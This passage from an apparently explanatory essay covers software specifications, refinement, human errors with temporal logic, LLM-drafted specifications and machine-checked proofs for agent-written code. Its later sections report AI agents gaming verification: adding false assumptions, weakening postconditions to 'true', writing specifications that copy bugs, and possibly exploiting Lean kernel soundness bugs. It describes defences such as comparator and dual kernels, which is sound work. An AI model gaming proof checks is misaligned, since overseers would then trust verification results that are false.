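Morgan changes the definition of refinement instead. His method tracks a "shadow", the set of values the secret could still have, given what an observer has seen. If the secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the program reveals that it is odd, the shadow shrinks to 1 and 3. A refinement may enlarge the shadow but never shrink it, so nobody can replace "choose any value" with "output the secret".

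The drawback is that Morgan has to assume a more powerful observer. Suppose a program copies the secret into a visible variable v and immediately overwrites v with 0. An observer who sees only the final value learns nothing. Now suppose the next instruction is "choose any value for v". A programmer may delete the overwriting, since it no longer serves a purpose, and may implement "choose any value" by leaving v unchanged. After these two ordinary edits, v contains the secret. Morgan wants programmers to be able to make such edits without searching the whole program for secrets. He therefore assumes that the observer sees every intermediate value of v and which branch the program takes, so the original program already counts as insecure.

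Programs that run several tasks at once need further conditions. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how tasks exchange messages under the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems. When a recipient's queue is full, a `send` operation can either report this or silently discard the message. Both versions refine a specification that describes only the contents of the queues. But the sender learns something about the recipient from the report, which the security policy may forbid.

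Their method matches each step of the implementation with a step of the specification that has the same standing under the security policy. Any step without a match must be invisible to the tasks that the policy protects against. They found two leaks in the multicore standard that earlier work had reported in the single-core one. Their repair included letting messages get lost when a queue is full. The system's owner has to decide whether secrecy is worth the lost messages, since that can't be settled by proof.

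The proof for the message system took four weeks. The implementation had 260 lines, the proof that it refines the specification had 848, and the extra security check had 48. Sun and colleagues conclude that security adds little work to an ordinary refinement proof. That seems fair, but the ordinary proof was already more than three times as long as the code, and few teams that delegate code to agents are likely to have one. The method also excludes specifications that leave open choices whose outcome an observer can see, even one for a program that prints "true" or "false" at random. It doesn't cover timing either.

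*Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) shows that, in its framework, security carries over automatically to a refinement that adds no events or state variables. But a log or a cache adds a state variable, so an agent could easily break this condition while making a sensible improvement.

A library component can meet its specification and still cause a leak. Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, describe a program that protects a secret when it uses a stack that performs one operation at a time. If the program instead uses a published concurrent stack, which is a valid refinement of the first, some ways of scheduling the program's tasks make a public variable equal the secret. Attiya and Enea's stronger form of refinement prevents this by requiring a "forward simulation", which matches each step of the implementation,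 in order, with steps of the specification. For some components, no implementation meets this requirement against the usual one-at-a-time specification, and for others, only slower implementations do.

### Hyrum's law

Once code is in use, its callers begin to depend on choices that the contract left open. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, who observed that with enough users, somebody will depend on each observable behavior of a system, whatever its contract promises.

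Suppose the bank also has an operation that lists an account's transfers, and its contract allows any order. The first agent happens to write code that returns the newest first, and the statements page shows the first ten entries as "latest transfers". A year later another agent rewrites the operation, the order changes, and the page shows customers the wrong transfers. By Meyer's rule the page is at fault because it relied on an order the contract didn't promise, but the bank still has a broken page. The first agent's choice of order had in effect become part of the interface without the contract's owner ever seeing it.

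*Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* (2020) describes a grey area in real libraries, where the published interface permits a change but other programs rely on behaviour that is undocumented or even contradicts the documentation. It cites Firefox and its font library, fontconfig, as an example.

*Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) gives the example of a text-processing method that originally returned a copy of an internal list of words. A later change to the list it returned changed the method's behaviour for its callers. Without running the code, tools can detect changes to an operation's declared form quite accurately, but they can't reliably detect changes in its behaviour. An owner who checks only the declared interface will therefore miss some behavioural changes.

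Hyrum's law is easy to exaggerate. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review, finds that most breaking changes never affect the programs that use a library, because those programs either don't use the changed part or don't upgrade. When a change does cause damage, it most often comes from an indirect dependency, a library that another library uses. A company that lets agents rewrite its own components may have less protection, since all the callers probably get the new version at once. It could shuffle the order of the list during testing so that pages which depend on the order fail early, but somebody first has to realise that the order is the implementer's choice.

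### Incomplete contracts

The economists Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that listing every case in a contract is too expensive. They distinguish specific rights, which the contract spells out, from residual rights of control, which cover every case the contract omits. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it.

One of their applications is the client list of an insurance business. If the insurer owns the list, a salesperson needs its permission to sell those clients another company's policies. If the salesperson owns it, the insurer needs the salesperson's permission to approach the clients. Even if the contract is otherwise identical, whoever owns the list decides what the contract leaves out.

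A bank normally owns the code that an agent writes for it, so it legally has the residual rights and can overrule any choice the agent makes. In practice, the agent chooses first, usually without telling the bank, and the bank can overrule only the choices it finds out about. Someone who owns a specification but never looks at the code therefore has much less residual control than their legal position suggests.

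The same is partly true of employees, who also make many decisions that nobody reviews. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) explains why those decisions are usually acceptable. It treats the objective that designers give an AI system as an incomplete contract, and compares a robot with a human worker whose job is to carry boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract never mentioned vases, because law and shared norms fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such background and may knock the vase over.

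Today's coding agents are much better at this than the robot. An agent asked to write `transfer` would almost certainly leave c and d unchanged, because it has learned from human writing and code what a bank transfer is. Such knowledge is probably the main reason teams get good software from weak specifications. But the good result then depends on the agent's judgement, and the contract doesn't protect the bank if another agent judges differently.

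The bank can take back some of these decisions with default rules. A frame condition, for example, rules out every change to the data that the specification doesn't mention. A harness that gives the agent's code no network access similarly prevents one kind of disclosure. For the remaining cases, the bank could tell the agent to stop and ask whenever the specification allows several answers. But people would then spend much of their time answering questions, many of them trivial, and the agent still wouldn't ask about a choice it hadn't noticed making, such as numbering the receipts in order.

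## Can people write and check a specification correctly?

When an agent asks what the bank wants, someone has to answer correctly, and someone has to notice if the resulting specification is still wrong. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that code meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes what people want. A proof is a form of verification, so it can succeed even when the specification is nonsense.

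### Three ways to get a specification wrong

A specification can contradict itself, it can be true only because its condition never arises, or it can omit something people want.

Jaeger and Hardin give an example of a contradictory specification in B, a method for developing software together with proofs. The specification declares a variable *v* that must be a natural number equal to both 0 and 1. No such number exists, yet most B tools report the specification as "100% proven", even if the developer adds the claim that 0 = 1. The tools can prove any claim because they assume that *v* is both 0 and 1, and anything follows from a contradiction.

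B doesn't require anyone to show that a suitable *v* exists until they implement the specification. The programmer then has to give *v* a value, and no value meets both conditions. Implementing the specification therefore exposes the contradiction, while proofs about the specification alone may not. Jaeger and Hardin warn that some security certifications require a formal specification but no formal implementation, so a contradictory specification could be certified.

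No procedure can find every contradiction, and some look harmless. Another of Jaeger and Hardin's examples is a function on the natural numbers whose value falls whenever its input rises. If the function starts at 5, it reaches 0 within five steps and then cannot fall further. An agent that must prove its code correct will usually run into a contradiction of this kind. An agent that works from ordinary language may follow one of two conflicting requirements without mentioning the other.

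A rule is vacuous when it holds only because its condition never arises. Suppose the bank requires a manager's approval for every transfer above 10,000. Code satisfies this rule if it rejects all such transfers, or if it mistakenly records amounts in thousands, so that no transfer ever seems to exceed 10,000. Jaeger and Hardin also mention a similar fault in a well-known textbook specification for a database of people. Every new entry needed a father and a mother already in the database, but the database started empty, so nobody could add the first person.

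*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an incomplete specification that expert reviewers labelled "strong". An AI model had drafted it for a program that was supposed to return the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. It also needed to require that every element in both lists appear in the result.

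Omissions are probably the hardest of these faults to find. A contradiction obstructs anyone who tries to build the program, and a tool can search for a case that triggers a vacuous rule. But noticing an omission requires knowing what people want, which Lahiri points out only the user can settle.

### Writing rules about time

Many requirements concern the order of events, and people often write these in linear temporal logic. Its main operators are "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", and a condition without any operator applies only to the first moment. If the bank must block a card in the step after a customer reports it stolen, the rule is

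always(stolen ⇒ next(blocked))

Without "always", the rule covers only a card that the customer reports at the very first step.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) tested how well people who had already studied or used this logic could translate short English sentences into formulas, and formulas into English.

| Group | Wrong answers, English to logic | Wrong answers, logic to English |
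|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". In reading them, people had the most trouble with "until". "x until y" means that y must eventually happen, but half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 missed this. A bank that writes "the account stays frozen until the customer confirms their identity" has therefore promised that the customer will confirm, which it can't guarantee. Some participants wrote "always red, until not red", which contradicts itself unless the light is off at the start.

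These error rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes in everyday work. Greenman and colleagues chose many of the questions because they had revealed misunderstandings in an earlier round. They also asked the students not to test what their formulas meant, and a tool might have caught some of the mistakes. Still, more than a quarter of the participating researchers' formulas were wrong, though most of these researchers worked at least partly in formal methods.

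People made about half as many mistakes reading formulas as writing them, which seems to favour having an AI system write the formulas and a person read and approve them. But a reviewer also has to decide whether the rules are good enough, which is harder than translating a formula correctly.

### Judging whether rules are good enough

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who didn't move. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 cases, each with a starting map and a set of rules limiting how blue could move. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a related notation that can also express time limits and quantities.

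Participants had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win. They could answer that every path obeying the rules would win, that no path could obey them, or that some path could obey them and still lose. The rules are a contradictory specification in the second case and an incomplete one in the third.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half the rule sets in the pool were valid.

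Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both for rules that guaranteed a win and, wrongly, for rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning path. A reviewer with this bias would let faulty specifications through, which is worse than rejecting sound ones.

Participants' confidence was little help in spotting their mistakes, because on average they were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 who knew formal methods were very confident in both cases. Familiarity with formal methods was only weakly associated with higher scores.

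Siu and colleagues tested whether notation affected people's scores by showing some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their scores. An agent that translates its formulas into plain English may therefore make users more comfortable without making them better at judging the specification.

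The experiment was limited because it used an artificial game, brief training and few expert participants. A bank employee who reviews payment rules, by contrast, knows what usually goes wrong with payments and may lose their job over a bad approval. Siu and colleagues don't apply the 45% to real systems. But they do show how little evidence there was that people can easily interpret temporal-logic specifications. Of 25 papers they found that made this claim, none had tested it on anyone but its authors.

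In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement by making them check the rules actively. All 55 participants received videos, tutorials and practice questions, and most then judged ten cases of a similar game. A control group just answered. Two other groups had to draw three paths that obeyed the rules and won before they could answer "valid", or one path that obeyed the rules and lost before they could answer "invalid". The software told one of these groups whether its paths obeyed the rules.

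The control group scored 62%, the group that drew paths without feedback scored 66%, and the group that drew paths with feedback scored 67%. The differences were not significant, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 45%, because this experiment had only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also found no significant difference between valid and invalid rules, so the tendency to answer "valid" needs more testing.

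The drawings suggest why the exercise had so little effect. When the rules were faulty, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. After finding three ways to win, they concluded that losing was impossible. One participant did better by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught, then looking for any rule that would stop it. Someone reviewing an agent's specification could likewise look for the worst program that would satisfy it.

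### Letting an AI system draft the specification

An AI system can draft a formal specification in seconds, but it is difficult to measure how good the draft is. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could write specifications in Rocq, a system for writing and checking proofs, for 164 small programming problems. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted the correct outputs and couldn't prove that it accepted any of the wrong ones. The best model, from late 2025, wrote passing specifications for 28% of the problems.

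Experts' specifications for the same problems did hardly better than the models'. The strongest prover could confirm in only 30% of cases that the experts' specifications accepted all the correct outputs, so much of the failure came from the proving and not from the specifications. The models also made many syntax errors, which are harmless because the tool rejects them at once.

A more worrying fault appears when a model drafts a specification for code that already exists. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them faulty. They gave three models each program and its problem description, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. A good specification should make a faulty program fail verification.

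Each model produced a specification that clearly captured the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Most of the other drafts also failed verification or didn't parse, so they did not approve a faulty program. But 4% to 9% of the faulty programs, depending on the model, passed verification against the specification drafted for them. These specifications more often copied the bug than were simply too loose. A person who asks an agent to write code and then specify it could therefore receive a proof that the code meets a specification containing the same bug.

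These results are probably worse than a careful team would get today. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes, and the strongest model they used, GPT-5.5, is no longer among the best. They also couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been good. However, better models may still write specifications that follow the existing code, because those specifications pass verification more often. For correct programs, models that saw only the code wrote specifications that passed 23% of the time. The rate fell to 18% when they also saw the requirement, and to 9% when they saw the requirement and the function's declaration but not its code. Rewarding an agent for successful proofs therefore gives it a reason to describe the code instead of the requirement.

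People may not notice the difference between AI-drafted specifications and reference ones. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated the AI-drafted ones about as highly for how clearly and how well they captured what a program was meant to do. But these ratings measure impressions, and the capture-the-flag players also had a good impression of many rules that were wrong.

Agents can also ask about the requirements before they write anything. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could first question a simulated client. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed all the tests in 6% of the tasks without questions, 49% with questions, and 75% with the complete requirements from the start. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% with questions.

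Agents clearly do better when they ask the client questions, but the jump from 6% overstates how much of the gain comes from understanding the client's wishes. The tests also depended on details that an agent could hardly guess, such as the format of inputs and outputs. The simulated client was also ideal, because it was a language model that was given every requirement, and a second model checked each of its answers. Real clients often haven't made up their minds. Even when the client had fully explained the requirements, agents later answered incorrectly on 3% to 6% of them, depending on the model.

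*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a simple rule for when a question is worth asking:

value of asking = expected loss without an answer − cost of getting the answer

If a wrong guess about unknown jurisdictions would cost the shop 5,000 and the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong, the expected loss is 500. Asking a question is then well worth it if answering takes 20 worth of somebody's time. The rule doesn't help with ambiguities the agent hasn't noticed.

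### Is a specification shorter than the code?

People who trust specifications often argue that they are much shorter than code and therefore easier to check. There are good examples of this. Jaeger and Hardin specify the whole-number square root *r* of a number *n* in one line:

r² ≤ n < (r + 1)²

For *n* = 10, only *r* = 3 qualifies, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The line stays the same no matter how long or clever the code is. Lahiri adds that one well-chosen invariant for a class can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

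The usual reply is that a specification detailed enough to settle every decision is about as long as the code. One of Yang and colleagues' problems is to sort every third element of a list and leave the others in place. A Python programmer can do this in three lines, but the Rocq specification takes 14 because it has to state separately that the output contains the same elements as the input, that every third element is in order, and that the others haven't moved.

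A specification can also be short because it just repeats the code. Wang and colleagues describe a contest problem about a diamond that starts as one cell and grows at each step by every cell that shares a side with it. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1, the number of cells in the *n*th diamond. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that the result must equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, which the verifier proved immediately. A person who reads that specification has to work out whether the formula is right, just as they would from the code. Given the problem description as well, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that built up the count step by step. This was closer to the description but several times as long as the code, and the verifier couldn't prove it.

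Length is a poor guide to a specification's quality. In *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026), one AI tool wrote a specification of about 1,597 lines and another wrote about 193, but the longer one didn't consistently lead to better software. Length also may not determine how hard a specification is to check. The rules in the capture-the-flag experiment had only 17 to 49 symbols, and people did badly on both the shorter and the longer ones.

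A specification probably helps its reader most when it leaves out decisions the reader doesn't care about. Someone who needs a square root doesn't care how the program finds it, so a one-line specification is enough. A specification for business software can leave out less. Most of what the shop's pricing function does follows rules about discounts, tax or rounding that somebody at the shop cares about, so the specification has to include nearly all of it. For such programs, reading the specification instead of the code saves less effort than the square-root example suggests.

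A reader can safely skip some parts of a formal specification, such as loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. Many verifiers need these invariants to find a proof, but if one is wrong, the proof normally fails. A reader can't skip axioms, because the verifier accepts them without proof, and two contradictory axioms would let it prove anything, as with *v*. The longer specification for the diamond relied on axioms.

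*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* describes five levels of detail for specifying the same change. The lowest is a one-sentence request. Higher levels add normal examples, then counterexamples and a list of things the change should not do, then a decision table, and finally formal properties. How much detail each task needs is still an open question. The paper proposes to study it by measuring the total cost of specification, checking and rework.

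### Examples, counterexamples and seeded faults

People seem to judge concrete cases better than general rules. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that has a language model write several candidate programs and then looks for inputs that give different outputs. If a developer wants the elements that two lists share, the tool might show the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the output 2, 2. A developer who rejects this output has decided that the result should contain no repeats, and the tool discards the candidates that include them. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

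This study was small and used short benchmark problems, but its effect was much larger than any in the experiment where people drew their own paths. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. One likely reason for the larger effect is that TiCoder picks cases where different readings of the request give different results, whereas people who choose their own examples tend to pick ones that confirm what they already think.

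People can also use examples to test a specification before any code exists. The specification should accept the correct output for a given input and reject an altered output. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct list of shared elements is 2, 3. A specification that experts had labelled "strong" accepts 2, 3 but also accepts the empty list, which shows that it doesn't require every shared element to be included. According to Lahiri, automated checks of this kind found three specifications in one benchmark that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent. The method depends on good examples, and somebody still has to know the correct output for each one.

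There is less evidence about how best to show people counterexamples. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) suggests that an agent could show counterexamples and ask for the person's judgement before revealing its recommendation. That order might counteract people's tendency to approve, but it needs testing. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that a tool that generated examples helped people with a background in logic correct their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations, but the paper does not measure the effect.

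A vacuity check requires one particular example. For a rule of the form "whenever P, then Q", Jaeger and Hardin recommend that tools also require a proof that P can happen. For the bank's rule on large transfers, someone would have to produce a transfer above 10,000 that goes through with a manager's approval. This requires slightly more than showing that P can happen, but it also catches code that rejects every large transfer. Jaeger and Hardin support the check with logic, not measurements, but it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the reviewer's intuition.

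There is better evidence on seeded faults, which are errors deliberately added to code. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, added such faults to 794 verified Dafny programs, for example by swapping an operator or deleting a statement, and then ran the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts the altered program, the specification may be too weak to detect the fault. On average, the specifications detected 82% of the seeded faults.

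A person has to examine the faults that survive. One person spent eight hours examining 284 of them in 24 randomly chosen files. Of these, 157 were harmless because the altered program still behaved the same way, 50 were unclear, and 77 pointed to five weak specifications. One weak specification, for a function that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value, so a function that did nothing would have passed.

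Spending eight hours to find five weak specifications in about 1,200 lines of code seems worthwhile for a payment system, though probably not for a web page. Amaral and colleagues expect developers to use the tool on each new component as they write it, which would leave fewer cases to inspect at a time. Agents could probably take over much of the sorting, since deciding whether two small programs behave the same is a well-defined task.

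But seeding faults only tests how well a specification protects what the code already does. Small edits to a simple `transfer` would probably never produce the version that moves money from account c to account d. And if neither the specification nor the code deals with unknown jurisdictions, no seeded fault will reveal that the shop has customers there. This is a particular risk when the same agent writes both, because it is likely to overlook the same cases in each.

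## What a machine-checked proof covers and where its guarantee ends

Once people have a specification they accept, they can demand a proof that the code meets it. How much control this gives them depends on what the proof does not cover.

### From specification to verdict

In Dafny, the author puts the code and its contract in the same file. The verifier combines them into proof obligations, which are logical statements that must all be true if the code meets the contract. Take the bank's `transfer`, with the added invariant that no balance may fall below zero. The code subtracts x from account a, so the verifier has to establish that

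balance(a) ≥ x ⇒ balance(a) − x ≥ 0

The left side is the precondition, and the right side is the invariant after the subtraction. The postcondition for account b gives another obligation. In the version with the hidden fee of 1, it is

old balance(b) + x − 1 = old balance(b) + x

which is false whatever the balance is.

Dafny passes the obligations to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make them false. Dafny accepts the code if the solver proves that no such values exist, and rejects it if the solver finds some. Without the precondition, the solver could find a balance of 100 and a transfer of 130. The solver may also run out of time without determining whether the code is correct. The programmer then has to add hints, such as loop invariants, or simplify the code.

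Lean is a programming language in which the author usually supplies a proof along with the program. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof against fixed logical rules. The check is the same whether a person, a search program or an AI system found the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces this design to Stanford LCF, an early proof assistant. People have since used tools of this kind to verify a C compiler and the core of an operating system.

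### What the verdict rests on

An accepted proof is only as good as the things it depends on, which engineers call the trusted computing base.

- The specification has to describe what people want, since the proof covers nothing else.
- The checker has to reject false proofs, and the scripts around it have to report its verdict correctly.
- The compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code, because the proof is usually about the source while the computer runs the translation.
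- The hardware and operating system have to behave as expected, and memory must not run out.
- The unverified code that the program calls has to do what the proof assumes. A proof about `transfer` might assume, for instance, that the database keeps whatever the program saves.

Assumptions about unverified code are hard to avoid in existing software. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) presents formal specifications and proofs for fixes to 500 real issues in Python projects. In one issue, a plotting library cut off parts of some histograms. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to fit tightly around all the points. The proof assumes as an axiom that an older function in the library returns every point in the right order. Proving the axiom, along with everything the older function calls, would have been infeasible, so Ma and colleagues tested it on many inputs instead.

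The proof also covers only a version of the fix written in a verification language, not the ordinary Python that the library runs. Ma and colleagues used tests and AI reviewers to compare the two versions, but no proof shows that they behave the same way.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

Within these limits, the guarantee holds no matter who or what wrote the code, even if it was a careless or hostile agent. A sound checker rejects any proof with a false step, so if it accepts the proof, the code has the property stated in the theorem. Code review, by contrast, depends on the reviewer noticing the problem. An agent can still do harm in ways the theorem doesn't cover, such as leaking a secret through permitted outputs.

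However, the agent must not be able to change what it has to prove. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, checked whether models had added a false assumption, from which anything can be proved, or had weakened a postcondition to "true". Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, copied only the agent's own sections into a fresh version of the project and rejected any proof that relied on an unapproved axiom. Of the specifications that their best agent failed to prove, 14% failed because the grader classified the attempt as cheating.

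The Lean reference manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" and recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. A person writes the theorem in a trusted place. Comparator builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, checks it with Lean's kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly that theorem. The guarantee still depends on Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator and the isolation, and on the person having stated the right theorem.

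The kernel has been less reliable than its small size suggests. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem, even a false one. Patrick Hulin had found one of them with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug didn't affect comparator, according to Lean (2026), but the other one did, according to the Lean (2026) release notes.

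Checking a proof with a second, independent kernel reduces the risk from a bug in the first, and Lean now lets comparator do this with one called nanoda. A false proof can still pass if both kernels have bugs. *Postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, that passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting an unrelated bug in each.

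Compiled code can also undermine a proof. Lean can save time in a proof by running compiled code and accepting the result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text operation that gave an empty text under its mathematical definition but the whole original text when compiled. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen that the proof relied on the compiler.

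Lean's developers fixed these bugs quickly, and none of the reports describes an agent using one to pass off faulty software as verified. But an agent rewarded for accepted proofs has a reason to look for such bugs, and models can now help find them. A team should probably allow only the standard axioms and check proofs with two up-to-date kernels, at least for important software.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

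Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers. This requires a complicated protocol, because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all, and servers can crash at any moment.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols. They found 16 bugs elsewhere:

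| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the solver crashed, a script could report that any program was correct |

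The omission in IronFleet's specification had not yet caused any harm, because the code guarded against carrying out the same request twice. But when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off this protection, the code still passed verification. In a bank, carrying out a request twice could mean paying somebody twice. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the guarantee they were claiming.

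One of the 11 bugs in the connecting code arose partly in verified code. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another could crash while listing the missing requests. The function that made the list came from verified code and its logic was correct, but it ran out of stack memory, which the proof didn't cover.

Supporters of formal verification can fairly say that the proofs held wherever they applied. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bug reports from four unverified distributed systems over one year. Twelve concerned protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were larger, had many more users and were searched for bugs in a different way. But they give a good reason to expect fewer bugs in verified parts, because a verified part can break a proved property only if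 the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching one.

Sceptics can reply that the bugs were concentrated at the interfaces, where people had to state or assume how everything outside the verified code would behave. For example, Verdi's developers assumed that a server would receive each client request in one piece, but the network could deliver part of it first. This should worry a team that has people control the interfaces and leaves the code to agents, because its people are still handling the part where verified systems went wrong.

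It is also a small part, typically a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that focuses on this part, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code. A team that spends less time reading code because it is verified could therefore use that time to test these few hundred lines or extend the proofs to cover more of them. The evidence comes from only three research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues caution that they may have missed bugs in other parts of the trusted computing base.

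A proof of the design alone gives much less protection than a proof of the code. Verdi's developers verified a program that implements Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping servers consistent. Most other programmers write their own code from the published protocol, which also has a machine-checked proof. Lim, writing in 2026 for the testing company Antithesis, reports that the company found bugs in every such implementation it tested.

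The bugs in one of them, HashiCorp Raft, show how this happens. The protocol assumes that a server finishes each operation before starting the next. To save time, HashiCorp's programmers let a server process certain routine messages while it was busy with another operation. As a result, two servers could win the same election, and copies of the data could diverge. Antithesis has a commercial interest in such findings, but it published its bug report and test program. People who own a proved design but don't check how the code departs from it could easily miss similar bugs.

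### How often agents' proofs succeed

Proofs used to take too much expert time to be practical for most software, but agents are changing this quickly. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and asked them for code with a proof, usually allowing five attempts.

| Language | Tasks solved by the best single model | Tasks solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
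| Verus, for programs in Rust | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

These 2025 figures partly reflect easy specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes and judged about 9% of the specifications to be too weak and another 15% to be poor translations of the originals.

By May 2026, Yao's agent, which used GPT-5.4, had solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from the same benchmark. The improvement is large, though the result isn't directly comparable with the table because the agent worked on a subset of the tasks, could call the model up to 50 times and could search Lean's mathematics library. Kan and Kan (2026) report in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 proved every statement they gave it in Coq, the older name for Rocq, without expert help. These included all 318 statements from a library on which earlier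 AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

Whole projects are harder. Ye and colleagues gave agents 90 minutes to write and prove the code for each of 43 multi-module projects. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. Where a proof is missing, the code may be wrong. In a few cases, agents replaced an algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove but less efficient, which the specifications allowed. Newer models would probably complete more of the projects.

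Getting the specification right may now be a bigger obstacle than proving that code meets it. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 fix their 500 Python issues and ran each project's hidden tests on the results. Without a formal specification, 85% of its fixes passed. Asking it to write its own specification and prove that its code met it made almost no difference. A correct specification raised the pass rate to about 95%.

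Some of that gain came from the specification showing the agent which code to change, but the gain was still about seven points larger than with this information alone. Only 56% of the specifications that the agent wrote for itself passed an audit by AI reviewers. Most of the others covered only part of the behaviour the issue required.

This suggests that people who supply a good specification contribute something agents can't yet reliably provide. But Ma and colleagues' pipeline, itself an AI system, wrote the correct specifications after seeing the correct fix and the hidden tests. People who specify new software have neither, so they may help an agent much less.

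### A program that agents wrote and proved

In 2026 agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Lean (2026) describes the work as autonomous, though according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) it took about 660 sessions over two months in a project run by Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers. The main theorem is that, for all data up to a size limit,

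decompress(compress(data)) = data

No test suite could establish this, because there are far too many possible inputs. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or other programs to be able to read it, so two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. lean-zip doesn't rely on this theorem alone, since the agents also proved other properties and the program passed a test suite.

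The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs. Its author removed the proofs and documentation so that the Claude agent searching for bugs wouldn't know the code was verified. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover.

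One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and lean-zip would crash trying to reserve the memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A request for an enormous amount of memory could overflow a calculation, causing the runtime to reserve only about 23 bytes and then write past the end of them. This bug affected every version of Lean released up to then.

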